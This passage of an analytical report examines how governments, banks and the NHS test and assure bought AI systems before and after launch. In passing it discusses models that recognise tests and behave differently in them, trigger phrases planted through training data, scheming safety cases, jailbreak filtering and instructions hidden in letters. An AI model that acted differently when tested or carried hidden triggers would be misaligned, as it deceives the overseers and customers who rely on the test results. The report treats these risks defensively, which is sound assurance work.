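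Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 of them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which have many of the government's law-enforcement uses of AI, had posted no update.

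Other agencies reclassified their tools instead. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which removed the obligation to apply the safeguards. Across the government, agencies decided that 110 uses on OMB's list of those presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. FedScoop identified only one waiver in use. It excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Energy Department did not class the tool as high-impact.

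Agencies have a reason to prefer reclassification to waivers. A waiver removes individual safeguards and must be recertified every year, while a finding that the use isn't high-impact removes all of them with no annual renewal. Many of the 110 findings may be correct, but the small number of waivers is poor evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements, because reclassification is an easier way to avoid them.

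Many agencies relied on the phrase "principal basis". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would close the loophole, but it would also cover tools that only sort files, so OMB would need lighter safeguards for minor uses.

### Disputes over hiring and loan fraud

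In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants and checking files before a job offer, are generally not high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), OPM reasons that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision.

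This reasoning is sound for the applicants whose files the official reviews. Suppose 500 people apply, a model recommends 50 of them, and the official reads only those 50 files. The other 450 are rejected on the model's recommendation alone. If the official also read a random 60 of the rejected files and found three strong candidates, the agency could estimate that the model had rejected about 22 strong candidates in total. Under OPM's advice, an agency might never run that test. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told Alder that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact.

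A similar dispute arose at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir for a pilot to find fraud in pandemic loans. In September the SBA's inspector general reported that the pilot appeared to be high-impact. According to Bracken (2026) in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

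The inspector general has the better argument, since OMB's presumed list includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The label also matters in practice. Suppose 2% of 100,000 loans are fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,800 fraudulent loans and 4,900 honest ones, so almost three-quarters of the flagged borrowers would be innocent. A pre-deployment test could reveal this before investigators start calling borrowers.

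The inspector general also found that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board, finished its AI strategy, created a process for identifying high-impact uses or listed the pilot in its inventory. The SBA accepted all six recommendations, which the inspector general will close once the agency shows evidence of the changes. The Government Accountability Office had already found in May that the SBA published no inventories for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

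### How Britain tested GOV.UK Chat

British departments have more detailed testing guidance but can adapt it as they see fit. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out nine testing modules, covering subjects such as data, fairness and resistance to attack. Testers from across government helped write the guidance (Central Digital and Data Office, *How do we test and assure AI in Government?*, 2025). A team sets performance targets at the start and usually ends its tests of a major system by recommending launch, launch with conditions or more work. It then checks whether staff can override the system, reverse its decisions and shut it down quickly.

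GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using the government's published guidance, is a well-documented example of such testing, although it is older than the framework. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023. GDS tested the system internally, including with a red-team exercise, then with a dozen users and finally with 1,000 (GDS, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024).

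About 70% of those users found the answers useful, but GDS found accuracy problems that it had to fix before a wider launch, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*. GDS then improved the search, set up the assistant to ask for clarification, and added filters on the model's inputs and outputs. It also ran two public pilots, the first on a web version, where 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and the second in the GOV.UK app, where 641 people asked 2,670.

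The table compares Boban's guidance with what the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (both 2026).

| Step in the guidance | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|
| Set performance targets | Six criteria, including accuracy and completeness, but no published pass marks |
| Test whether answers are right | Experts and automated graders; accuracy rose from 76% to 90% |
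| Test fairness between groups | No results by group |
| Attack the system | Red teaming with the AI Security Institute; filters blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts in the pilots |
| Try it with real users | Two pilots, with interviews, diaries and surveys |
| Record who approved the launch | A public announcement that does not name the approver |

Assessors judged answers strictly, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the failures were incomplete answers, which can still do harm. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* points out that an answer can state the general rule correctly but omit the exception that applies to the person asking. GDS does not say which sample produced the 90% figure or how many of the wrong answers could have cost someone money.

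GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, then out of every 100 such questions it answered about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and left 12 unanswered. Users' opinions are a poor guide to such errors. User satisfaction was 65% in the first pilot and 64% in the app pilot, although accuracy had improved considerably since the earliest tests. The app pilot figure also comes from only 45 survey responses.

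The jailbreak result is encouraging but mostly covers attempts by ordinary users. GDS could count only the attempts it recognised, so the total could omit subtle ones that succeeded. The red-team exercises were a harder test, but GDS has not published their success rates.

GDS decided that the evidence justified a staged launch, starting with all users of the app. According to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), the assistant opened to the public in May 2026, more than two years after the first pilot's results. GDS planned to test ways of adding it to the website later in the year. During development, GDS had aimed for each change to improve at least one criterion without making the others worse, an aim that, like Cohere's release rule, sets no absolute standard.

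Before the launch, the minister responsible, Ian Murray, told The Times that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's account of the pilots compares the assistant with consumer AI assistants but gives no accuracy rate for human advisers. GDS could test the minister's claim by blindly comparing the assistant's answers with those of call-centre staff.

### Two chatbots that failed in public

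New York City launched an AI chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online.

Lawyers from the departments that enforce these rules could probably have caught the errors by writing a few dozen questions to which the right answer was "no, that is illegal" and grading the replies. It is unclear whether the city ran such a test before launch. Reporters found the errors by asking questions of this kind when business owners were already relying on the service. Britain's first pilot also produced wrong answers, but GDS found them while the pilot was limited to 1,000 invited users, and kept working on the system.

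In 2023, Portugal's justice ministry launched a chatbot to answer simple legal questions. Tech Monitor reported that it had trouble when a BBC reporter asked whether a married person under 18 could start a company. The question combines a rule about age with one about marriage, so testers who check one rule at a time will miss it. Staff who register companies could have supplied such combinations from real cases, but it is unclear whether the ministry asked them.

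OMB's rules would not have required either check, because they apply only to US federal agencies. Even a federal version of these chatbots might have been exempt because it made no decisions. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the assistant's official transparency record, also describes a tool that makes no decisions for users and encourages them to check its sources. That advice helps users who already doubt an answer, but a shop owner who gets a clear, confident reply has little reason to check it.

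### What an agency owes the public

A bank can limit its assistant to simple complaints or to customers who use its app, but an agency has to serve everyone entitled to its service, including people who have no smartphone or speak little English. GDS recruited its app testers through Apple's TestFlight, a system for trying unfinished apps, so they were all willing to install trial software on an Apple device. They probably included few of the people who most need help with a benefits question. An agency therefore has to recruit those people separately and keep another way for them to get an answer. If an assistant receives a million questions a year, leaves 12% unanswered, and half of those people phone for six minutes each, the calls will take 6,000 staff hours a year.

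People can often appeal an agency's decisions, and successful appeals can show where a model goes wrong. But appeals are slow and miss some errors. If the disability summaries led to 5,000 wrongful refusals and one claimant in ten appealed, the agency would hear about only 500. It should also read a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

An appeal is harder to judge if the agency has deleted what the caseworker saw. The National Archives, the US records authority, advises in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An output may become one if staff rely on it to make a decision or circulate it, but agencies may destroy some AI records as soon as they no longer need them. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the August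 2026 guidance also exempts AI use for "personal convenience". That exemption is reasonable for a tool that tidies an email. For the disability summaries, the agency should keep each summary and the model version at least until the time for appeal has passed, and test before launch whether someone can reconstruct a decision from the file.

This work needs staff, and many agencies have lost staff. Brookings reported in April 2026 that the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges, strong risk management and continuous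 network monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, still wanted humans in the loop.

Rojas's conditions would limit the damage an agent could do to a computer network, but they wouldn't catch a disability summary that leaves out a diagnosis. His view also conflicts with OPM's reasoning. OPM exempts hiring tools from the safeguards on the assumption that an official independently reviews their output, and an agency can't rely on that assumption if it has no one to do the review.

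Like a bank, an agency can limit the launch to the number of cases its staff can check. If properly checking a disability summary against the file takes 20 minutes, 15 people working seven and a half hours a day can check about 340 a day. An agency that receives 1,000 claims a day can use the summaries for about 340 of them and handle the rest as before.

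## What customer testing adds to the developer's safety case

After testing, a bank or agency knows how its application handled a few hundred or a few thousand of its own cases. The developer has results from many more cases, but most of those cases are very different from the customer's. To decide whether to launch, the customer needs to combine both sets of results into one argument that the application is safe enough for its intended use.

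In its framework's section on customer-led testing, Cohere accepts that the analysis of whether a model is acceptable "must be adapted to the customer context" and may have to change when new needs emerge after launch. Customers may run extra tests before launch, and Cohere promises the support they need to meet their own thresholds. It also publishes guides to AI security and safety, and will carry out further evaluations with customers who ask.

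Under Cohere's release rule, by contrast, a model is acceptable for every customer if it is not significantly worse than the last one. A model can therefore pass at Cohere and fail at a bank even if both test it correctly. For example, suppose a model makes serious errors in 0.5% of letters about fees and 4% of letters about fraud. If 90% of the developer's test letters concern fees and the rest concern fraud, the developer will correctly measure an overall error rate of 0.85%. A bank that uses the same model for equal numbers of each will have an error rate of 2.25%.

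Customer-led testing is voluntary, however. Cohere does not require it before launch and does not commit to reconsidering a release if several customers' tests go badly.

### Joining the two arguments

Engineers already have ways to combine arguments about separate parts of a system. One is *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learning components that affect safety. Each component has a "safety contract" that pairs assumptions about its operating conditions with a guarantee about its performance under those conditions. Evidence for the assumptions can come from design analysis, field data or expert judgement. The guarantee for one component then supports the assumptions for the next, so engineers don't need a single, fragile statistical model of the whole system.

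With a bought language model, the same approach takes five steps:

1. The developer makes a claim about a named version of the model and supplies the evidence.
2. The developer lists every assumption of use on which the claim depends.
3. The customer gathers evidence that each assumption holds in its own setting.
4. The customer tests the finished application for harms that the developer's claim does not cover.
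5. A named person at the customer decides whether the whole argument justifies the launch.

The third step is easy to neglect because assumptions of use often look like background. The table shows how a bank might check four of these assumptions for its complaint assistant. The first comes from Cohere's framework, and the others are examples.

| Assumption of use | Why the developer's claim depends on it | How the bank can check | If it is false |
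|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace controls deter misuse | Cohere rates deliberate misuse as unlikely for this reason | Send forbidden requests from ordinary staff accounts and see whether security staff notice | Limit access until someone reads the logs |
| The customer uses the settings that the developer tested | Results apply only to that version, with those filters | Compare the live settings with the developer's test report | Give the developer's results less weight and test more cases |
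| The model cannot act without approval | A wrong letter usually does less harm than a wrong payment | Try to make the test system issue a refund | Remove the tool or add an approval step |
| Staff check each draft | Some errors in drafts are then tolerable | Plant wrong drafts and count how many staff catch | Cut the volume or add reviewers |

A check of this kind can also provide a number for the safety case. If 1% of drafts contain serious errors and staff catch 70% of those, 0.3% of the letters that go out will be seriously wrong. But if the bank planted only 60 wrong drafts and staff caught 42, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 80%. Even if the bank knew that exactly 1% of drafts contained serious errors, the share of letters sent out seriously wrong could then be between about 0.2% and 0.43%.

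Developers seldom give customers what they need for the first two steps. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the decision of RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write product code. They studied the danger of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They could attempt the exercise partly because Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, which could serve as the component case for the model. They concluded that customers would benefit from component safety cases like this one, but that developers of the most capable models do not currently make them available.

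Even DeepMind's published safety case would leave a customer unsure which system and uses it covers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind's paper did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind limited the case to internal deployment but gave few details of which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. A bank that received such a document would not know what uses the developer had assumed, so it could not check those assumptions.

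A joint argument can also be logically valid but reach a false conclusion because one of its assumptions is false. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) is about AI agents whose software proves that they stayed within set limits. Even with such a proof, an agent's record of a payment within budget does not show that the service charged no additional fees. The paper's questions are therefore who accepts each assumption, who takes responsibility for it and what happens if it fails. A bank can answer them in its safety case by naming an owner and a fallback for each assumption.

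Barrett and colleagues worry that a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the argument, since staff work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent document that nobody has thought through. They propose that the decision-maker should show an ability to explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the argument, and should record what they do not understand. A bank could, for instance, ask its head of complaints to predict what would happen if the developer's filter failed for a day. The researchers have devised tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. They did find that working through the argument changed both the system's design and the decision. A bank that writes its safety case only after testing loses that benefit.

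### The NHS's paired standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) has had standards for both halves of such an argument since 2009. DCB0129 applies to the makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that deploy them. Under each standard, a clinical safety officer, usually a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees an assessment of the risks to patients, and the organisation sets out its argument in a safety case report.

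The maker can reuse its DCB0129 report for every customer, but each hospital must assess the product in its own circumstances, even if a neighbouring hospital has already done so. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the maker must share this report with the deploying organisation. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, the maker can keep its risk files private and has to disclose only the remaining risks, for example in the manual. Banks, unlike hospitals, have to negotiate for the right to see a developer's report.

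A fault in TPP's version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates patients' risk of heart disease, shows why two assessments are needed. Errors in mapping medical codes led to wrong scores for at least 260,000 people, and nobody discovered or acted on the fault for seven years. A sound calculator can still produce wrong scores if the software around it supplies the wrong codes. Similarly, a language model can give wrong answers if it receives an outdated refund policy.

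The NHS's experience is less encouraging about whether organisations do the work. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported 14,747 deployments of digital products between them. The organisations that could also report on safety cases gave these results:

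| Safety case reports held | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Maker's and deployer's | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares total slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. At the median NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals or similar services), about a quarter of products had both reports.

A missing report does not prove that a product is dangerous. Many of these systems are old, and some have run for years without known trouble. The organisations also disagreed about what to count, with one trust listing three products and another more than a thousand. But Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the reports' quality, so every report counts equally in the figures. They know of safety cases that were barely altered templates, that nobody updated after the product changed, or that one organisation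 had copied from another. A deployer's report copied from elsewhere defeats the purpose of a second standard because it contains no evidence about the place where the product is used.

Some of the explanations are ordinary. One organisation did not ask for the maker's report during procurement because suppliers "should provide this by default". Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when they were due for development. Safety officers typically qualify after nine to twelve hours of training, and no central body monitors compliance. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 products, so at least some can manage the task.

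The current legal duty is only to "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements. Parliament has since created a duty to comply and made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards, but the 2018 versions remain in place for now. Focus groups told NHS England in 2025 that the standards should stay mandatory, that they cover AI poorly and that the arrangements for compliance are inadequate. The consultation was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it settles the changes.

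Banks can copy this division of work, but the NHS figures show the risk of relying on it without checks. Banks are better placed than many hospitals to make those checks, because their internal auditors can look for both halves of the safety argument before launch.

### How much a clean test should change the buyer's mind

Suppose a bank has read the developer's evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that its assistant makes serious errors in 0.3% of cases and a 40% chance that it does so in 3%. The bank then tests 100 representative cases and finds no serious errors. An assistant with the lower rate would get through 100 cases without an error 74% of the time, and one with the higher rate only 4.8% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these figures:

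confidence after the test = (0.60 × 0.74) ÷ (0.60 × 0.74 + 0.40 × 0.048) ≈ 96%

A modest test can therefore settle which of the two error rates is right if they are far apart and errors are fairly common. It can also reverse the bank's view, since one serious error would still leave the bank 69% confident of the lower rate, but two would leave it only 18% confident.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much testing the developer's evidence saves the bank. Without that evidence, the bank might have started at 20% confidence instead of 60%. A clean test of 100 cases would then raise its confidence only to 80%, and it would need about 165 clean cases to reach 96%. In this example, good evidence from the developer is worth about 65 of the bank's own test cases.

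Customer testing adds almost nothing when the possible failure rates are very low. An assistant that fails once in a million cases and one that fails once in ten thousand would each almost certainly pass a test of 100 cases. A clean result therefore raises the bank's confidence that it has the better assistant from 60% to only about 60.2%, and reaching 95% would take about 25,600 cases without a failure. The difference still matters, because at 200,000 letters a year the better assistant would fail about once every five years and the worse one about 20 times a year.

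For a common error such as a wrong refund, the bank's own test can be the strongest evidence in the joint argument. For a rare and severe failure, the bank has to rely on the developer's evidence and on measures that limit the damage, such as denying the model access to payment systems, unless software can check for the failure. In that case the bank can test for it by running tens of thousands of cases.

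The 60% is a judgement that can't be looked up in a system card. It should concern the bank's application, so a developer's result for a model without documents deserves less weight if the bank will attach its own documents. The calculation also assumes only two possible error rates, though real rates can take other values. Barrett and colleagues would call that simplification a "felicitous falsehood", an idealisation that is acceptable if it is true enough for the decision. The bank can check this by repeating the calculation with other rates and starting points and seeing whether the decision changes.

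### Why the layers do not simply multiply

A bank that has the developer's tests, an outside tester's report and its own results may feel safer than it is. If each set of tests catches 80% of faults, independently of the others, then 0.8% of faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would escape all three.

But if one fault in ten is invisible to all three layers, together they miss about 101 faults in 1,000, even if each catches 80% on average (89% of the visible faults and none of the others). A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the 101 to 100. A check that caught only half of all faults, but caught the hidden ones as often as the rest, would reduce it to 51. A bank that can add only one more check should therefore choose one that works differently from the existing layers, even if it is less thorough.

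If the developer, the outside tester and the bank all use the same public benchmark, they repeat one test and all miss any problem it doesn't cover. The model's training data may also have included the questions. The bank can avoid both problems with little effort by testing the model on complaints it has recently received, which no other party has.

The developer, external testers and customer may also use the same language model to grade answers, in which case a wrong answer that it marks as correct will pass at every stage. Using a grader from a different developer reduces this risk but does not remove it, so specialists still need to read a sample of the answers.

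If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the results of developer, external and customer testing can all be misleading. In the earlier example, suppose the assistant recognises half of the 100 test cases and makes no errors in those. An error-free result then provides only as much evidence as 50 ordinary cases, and raises the bank's confidence to 86% rather than 96%. If the assistant recognises 90 of the cases, the bank's confidence rises to only 66%. A customer is well placed to reduce this problem because it can test genuine letters on the system it will use after launch, with the same instructions. These tests are harder to distinguish from real work than invented questions are.

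Flaws hidden in training are harder for a customer to find. For example, someone may have planted text in the training data that makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The bank could test thousands of ordinary complaints without using that phrase. The developer and outside testers with deep access can examine the training records and the model's internal workings, but the bank's main defence is to limit the harm the model can do. If the assistant can only draft letters, a hidden instruction to move money will have no effect.

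Planting faults can show whether different layers of testing miss the same problems. Someone outside the testing teams could put 200 faults into trial versions of the application, such as an outdated policy or an instruction with the wrong deadline. If three independent layers each caught 80% of the faults, one or two would get past all three. If 20 did, the layers would clearly share a weakness, and testers could examine those 20 faults to find it. The exercise cannot reveal a weakness to faults that nobody thought to plant, so a good score is less informative than a bad one. In a harder version, a developer could train a flaw into a model and ask outside testers to find it.

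Barrett and colleagues also list attacks on the assurance process as a risk. If the developer, the external tester and the customer all rely on one set of test records, someone who alters those records can mislead all three, so each should keep its own copy.

### Whether the developer learns what customers find

A bank may discover that a model often misreads dates in scanned letters. Other customers would benefit if the developer knew, but whether the developer finds out depends partly on how it delivers the model.

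Cohere normally deletes customers' prompts and the model's replies on its own hosted platform after 30 days. Cohere's *Enterprise Data Commitments* allows staff to review material that suggests misuse. After removing details that identify customers, staff may also use this material to measure how well Cohere's models detect safety problems. Attempts to misuse a model can therefore inform later tests, but an ordinary mistake, such as a polite letter that states the wrong refund, probably would not, because it doesn't look like misuse.

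When customers use Cohere's models in private deployments or on other companies' cloud platforms, Cohere receives at most usage data, such as how often and for how long they use the service. Private deployments made up roughly 85% of its business in May 2025, according to *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* (Wang, 2025).

A customer can also ask Cohere to host the model without logging any prompts or replies. Cohere acknowledges that it cannot then monitor misuse in the same way, so it offers this only to customers who make additional commitments about how they will use the service. Cohere relies on these commitments in place of its own monitoring. The assumption about use is at least explicit, and a named customer has accepted it, but Cohere does not explain how it checks that customers keep their commitments.

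In September 2026, Cohere added an option to its own hosting service that prevents it from reading customers' data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that special hardware isolates and encrypts the data while the model processes it, so neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see it. The service also returns a signed report that lets the customer verify which hardware, software and security policies handled the request. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the service so outside auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. According to Kerner, it is not entirely clear whether the verification takes place on every request or only when the system starts.

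This strengthens the joint argument by giving the bank better evidence that its data stays private and that it is running the software it approved, but weakens it because the developer sees even less of what goes wrong. Customers have reasons to accept the developer's reduced visibility. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its policy on keeping data.

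The developer depends on customers to report failures. Cohere says it analyses customer feedback, but it does not describe how a customer's finding about wrong answers would inform its release decisions. DCB0129, by contrast, requires makers of health IT to manage risks that emerge from incidents reported to them.

Individual banks may also find too little to report. Suppose a fault affects 0.2% of cases. A bank that tests 300 cases has only a 45% chance of seeing the fault, and may dismiss a single example as bad luck. If ten such banks shared their results with the developer, it would have 3,000 cases and about six examples, enough to suggest a pattern.

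A bank can report faults to the developer without revealing customers' letters. A useful report would give the model version, settings, type of error, number of cases and failures, and an invented example that reproduces the fault. The bank should keep its sealed test cases to itself so that the developer cannot train on them.

A developer may still be reluctant to publicise bad news, so a shared record outside its control would be better. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases that oversight bodies could use to compare systems and trace changes. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of makers' reports for the NHS, preferably public, and a way for trusts to share their own assessments and quickly warn each other about incidents. Banks that use the same model could start with a much smaller shared record, provided their contracts let them share what they find.

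### Whether customer testing lets the developer off too lightly

One objection to customer-led testing is that it moves responsibility from the company that knows most about the model to one that cannot see inside it. The developer chose the training data, earns the fee and can repair the model. It can also make its own argument look stronger by assuming that customers will do the difficult parts, as in Cohere's low rating for malware. Moving responsibility to customers harms small buyers most. Kim and colleagues point out that many organisations that use AI lack the capacity or resources to design their own assurance process.

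Only the customer knows how the assistant will be used. A developer can't test the assistant against a bank's refund policy without having the policy, or find out whether the bank's staff read the drafts, so it can't know that the assistant is safe for every bank. The bank also decides which customers will deal with the assistant and can stop the launch.

The developer should test whatever is common to its customers, and each customer should test whatever is particular to its own use. Suppose testing for a general weakness, such as obeying instructions hidden in a letter, takes 500 hours. If 100 customers each did this, they would spend 50,000 hours on the same work. The developer could do it once and publish the results, leaving each customer to test only how its own application handles letters. For refund rules, it is more efficient for each customer to do the testing, because the developer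 would have to learn 100 different policies.

Assumptions of use need limits for the same reason. A developer can fairly assume that a person will read each letter before it goes out, because the customer can arrange that and check it. A contract that makes the customer responsible for ensuring that all output is accurate hands over the entire problem rather than stating an assumption. The developer should also state its assumptions before the sale, while the customer can still choose another model or budget for the extra staff.

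Liability could follow the same division. The bank should pay for errors caused by removing a human check it had promised, and the developer should pay if the bank met every assumption and the model still failed in a way the developer had said it would not. Many cases would be less clear, such as when an ambiguous policy and a model error together produce a wrong refund. The parties would need logs to work out what happened. A small customer may also lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

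The NHS results give the objection some practical support. Two parties had written duties, yet for most of the products nobody could produce a safety case from either. Dividing responsibility works only if each side's duty is clear and someone checks that both have met it. In the market for language models, the larger gap is currently on the developer's side, because a customer cannot test assumptions it has not been given. A bank that buys without a component safety case has to work out the assumptions from system cards, test reports and contract terms, and it should treat any it cannot check as false.

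## Keeping the evidence valid after launch

A safety case describes an application as it was when the bank tested it. Afterwards, the developer releases new models, staff rewrite the instructions, and customers send letters about products introduced since the test. Each change makes some of the evidence outdated, and others often find out before the bank does.

### What makes a test result expire

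The OCC's framework for examiners suggests that a bank reassess a use of AI after any material change, Morrison Foerster reports. The bank should decide before launch which changes count as material and which tests each one triggers. For the complaint assistant, the list might look like this:

| Change | Who knows first | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or retirement of the old one | Developer or cloud host | Everything |
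| New filter or safeguard under the same model name | Developer, sometimes alone | Harmless requests that the filter might block, then a sample of ordinary letters |
| New instructions | Project team | Everything, because one sentence can affect any reply |
| New or corrected documents | Department that owns the policy | Complaints that depend on those documents, and a sample of others |
| New tool | Project team and whoever grants access | Every action the tool allows, hidden instructions in letters, and the approval step |
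| New group of users | Often nobody, until someone reads the logs | A fresh random sample from that group |

Changes that only the developer knows about are the hardest to handle. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, users could not see some of the safeguards that restricted work on developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic later made them visible and apologised. Earlier that year, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, made it perform worse.

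Even an announced change can invalidate earlier test results. Anthropic has removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how much a model's replies vary, from the latest version of its API. A bank that kept the temperature low so that similar complaints received similar letters now has to rely on instructions for consistency, and test again how consistent the letters are.

A new group of users can raise the error rate even if the application doesn't change. Cohere includes unexpected patterns of use among the risks it considers after deployment. In the earlier example of fee and fraud letters, if fraud grows from 10% to 30% of complaints, the overall rate of serious errors rises from 0.85% to 1.55%.

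### Moving to a new version

To keep the version fixed, the bank first needs to request a dated release of the model instead of a general name that the seller can redirect to a newer one. Microsoft, which sells its own and other companies' models through its Foundry service, promises that a generally available model's weights (its internal values) stay fixed and that security patches do not affect its output. Microsoft does not mention content filters in this promise, so the bank should ask about those separately.

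On Microsoft's standard service, the customer also chooses when an application moves to a new model version. It can move as soon as there is a new default, move only when the current version retires, or never move, in which case it stops working at retirement. For the complaint assistant, the last setting is the safest if staff can take over the letters, because if the retirement deadline is missed, the assistant visibly stops working instead of sending customers letters from an untested model.

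The bank also needs a standing test set of ordinary complaints, rare but serious cases, attacks, and every failure it has already repaired. It should keep this set and the assistant's instructions in its own files. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close its Evals platform, where customers ran tests, and its service for storing reusable prompts, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. A customer that kept its tests only there had to move them, possibly when it also needed them to check a replacement model.

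Next, the bank runs the old and new versions side by side on the standing set and on incoming letters, but sends only the old version's replies. OpenAI advises customers to compare output, speed and cost in this way before they switch. According to baeke.info (2026), which summarises Microsoft's migration guidance, a new model may write longer and more hedged summaries, leave out data fields or use tools in a different order without causing an error message. Software can count missing fields, and specialists read the letters for which the two versions propose different refunds.

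If the new version passes, the bank can give it 5% of complaints, or about 40 a day, chosen at random so that staff can't pick the easy ones. After ten working days it will have drafted 400 letters. If specialists read every draft and 1% contain serious errors, they have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. Without that review, about four letters with serious errors would reach customers, compared with about 80 if the bank had switched all its complaints to the new version at once.

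Finally, the bank needs to be able to return to the old version, which means keeping the old instructions, the document index and access to the old model, and practising the switch. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the policy for Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer who goes 15 days without using a model that is due for retirement may lose access to it early. Running the standing set on the old version every week would avoid this and provide a continuing comparison.

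A fine-tuned model may have no direct successor. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop letting existing customers start self-service fine-tuning, and on 14 January it will shut down GPT-4o, including fine-tuned versions. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o models running until October 2027. A bank that fine-tuned GPT-4o on its own letters through OpenAI therefore has to move to another host or start again with a different design, and either choice requires a full test.

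### How much notice sellers give

The time available for this work depends on the seller's retirement policy. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out the rules for the platforms Anthropic runs, and Google Cloud publishes its own rules for the Gemini models.

| Seller | Notice before retirement | How long a version lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | At least a year from release for current models |
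| OpenAI | At least six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | No minimum in its notice policy |
| Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days | Usually 18 months from launch, but 12 for some suppliers' models |
| AWS Bedrock, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | Six months for most models, 45 days for others | Until at least the date on the model card, where there is one |
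| Google Cloud | Google sets the date once the next stable version is out | Beyond the release of its successor |

OpenAI's general promise of six months' notice is the longest, but it doesn't always give that much. On 14 October 2026, it told customers that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, three months later. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it cites neither in its schedule for these models. By the end of the month, OpenAI's community forum had a complaint thread about the lack of "required notice". If officials still used GPT-4o through OpenAI to score suppliers' bids, as in the government pilot, their trial on 200 tenders would no longer describe the scoring process after 14 January.

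Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is enough only for a customer that has prepared to replace it. On 23 November, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January, 60 days later, a period that included the holidays. If a bank spends two weeks testing the replacement, two weeks fixing problems and two weeks on a partial release, it has about two and a half weeks left for validation and approval. It would be better to start testing when a successor is released than to wait for the retirement notice.

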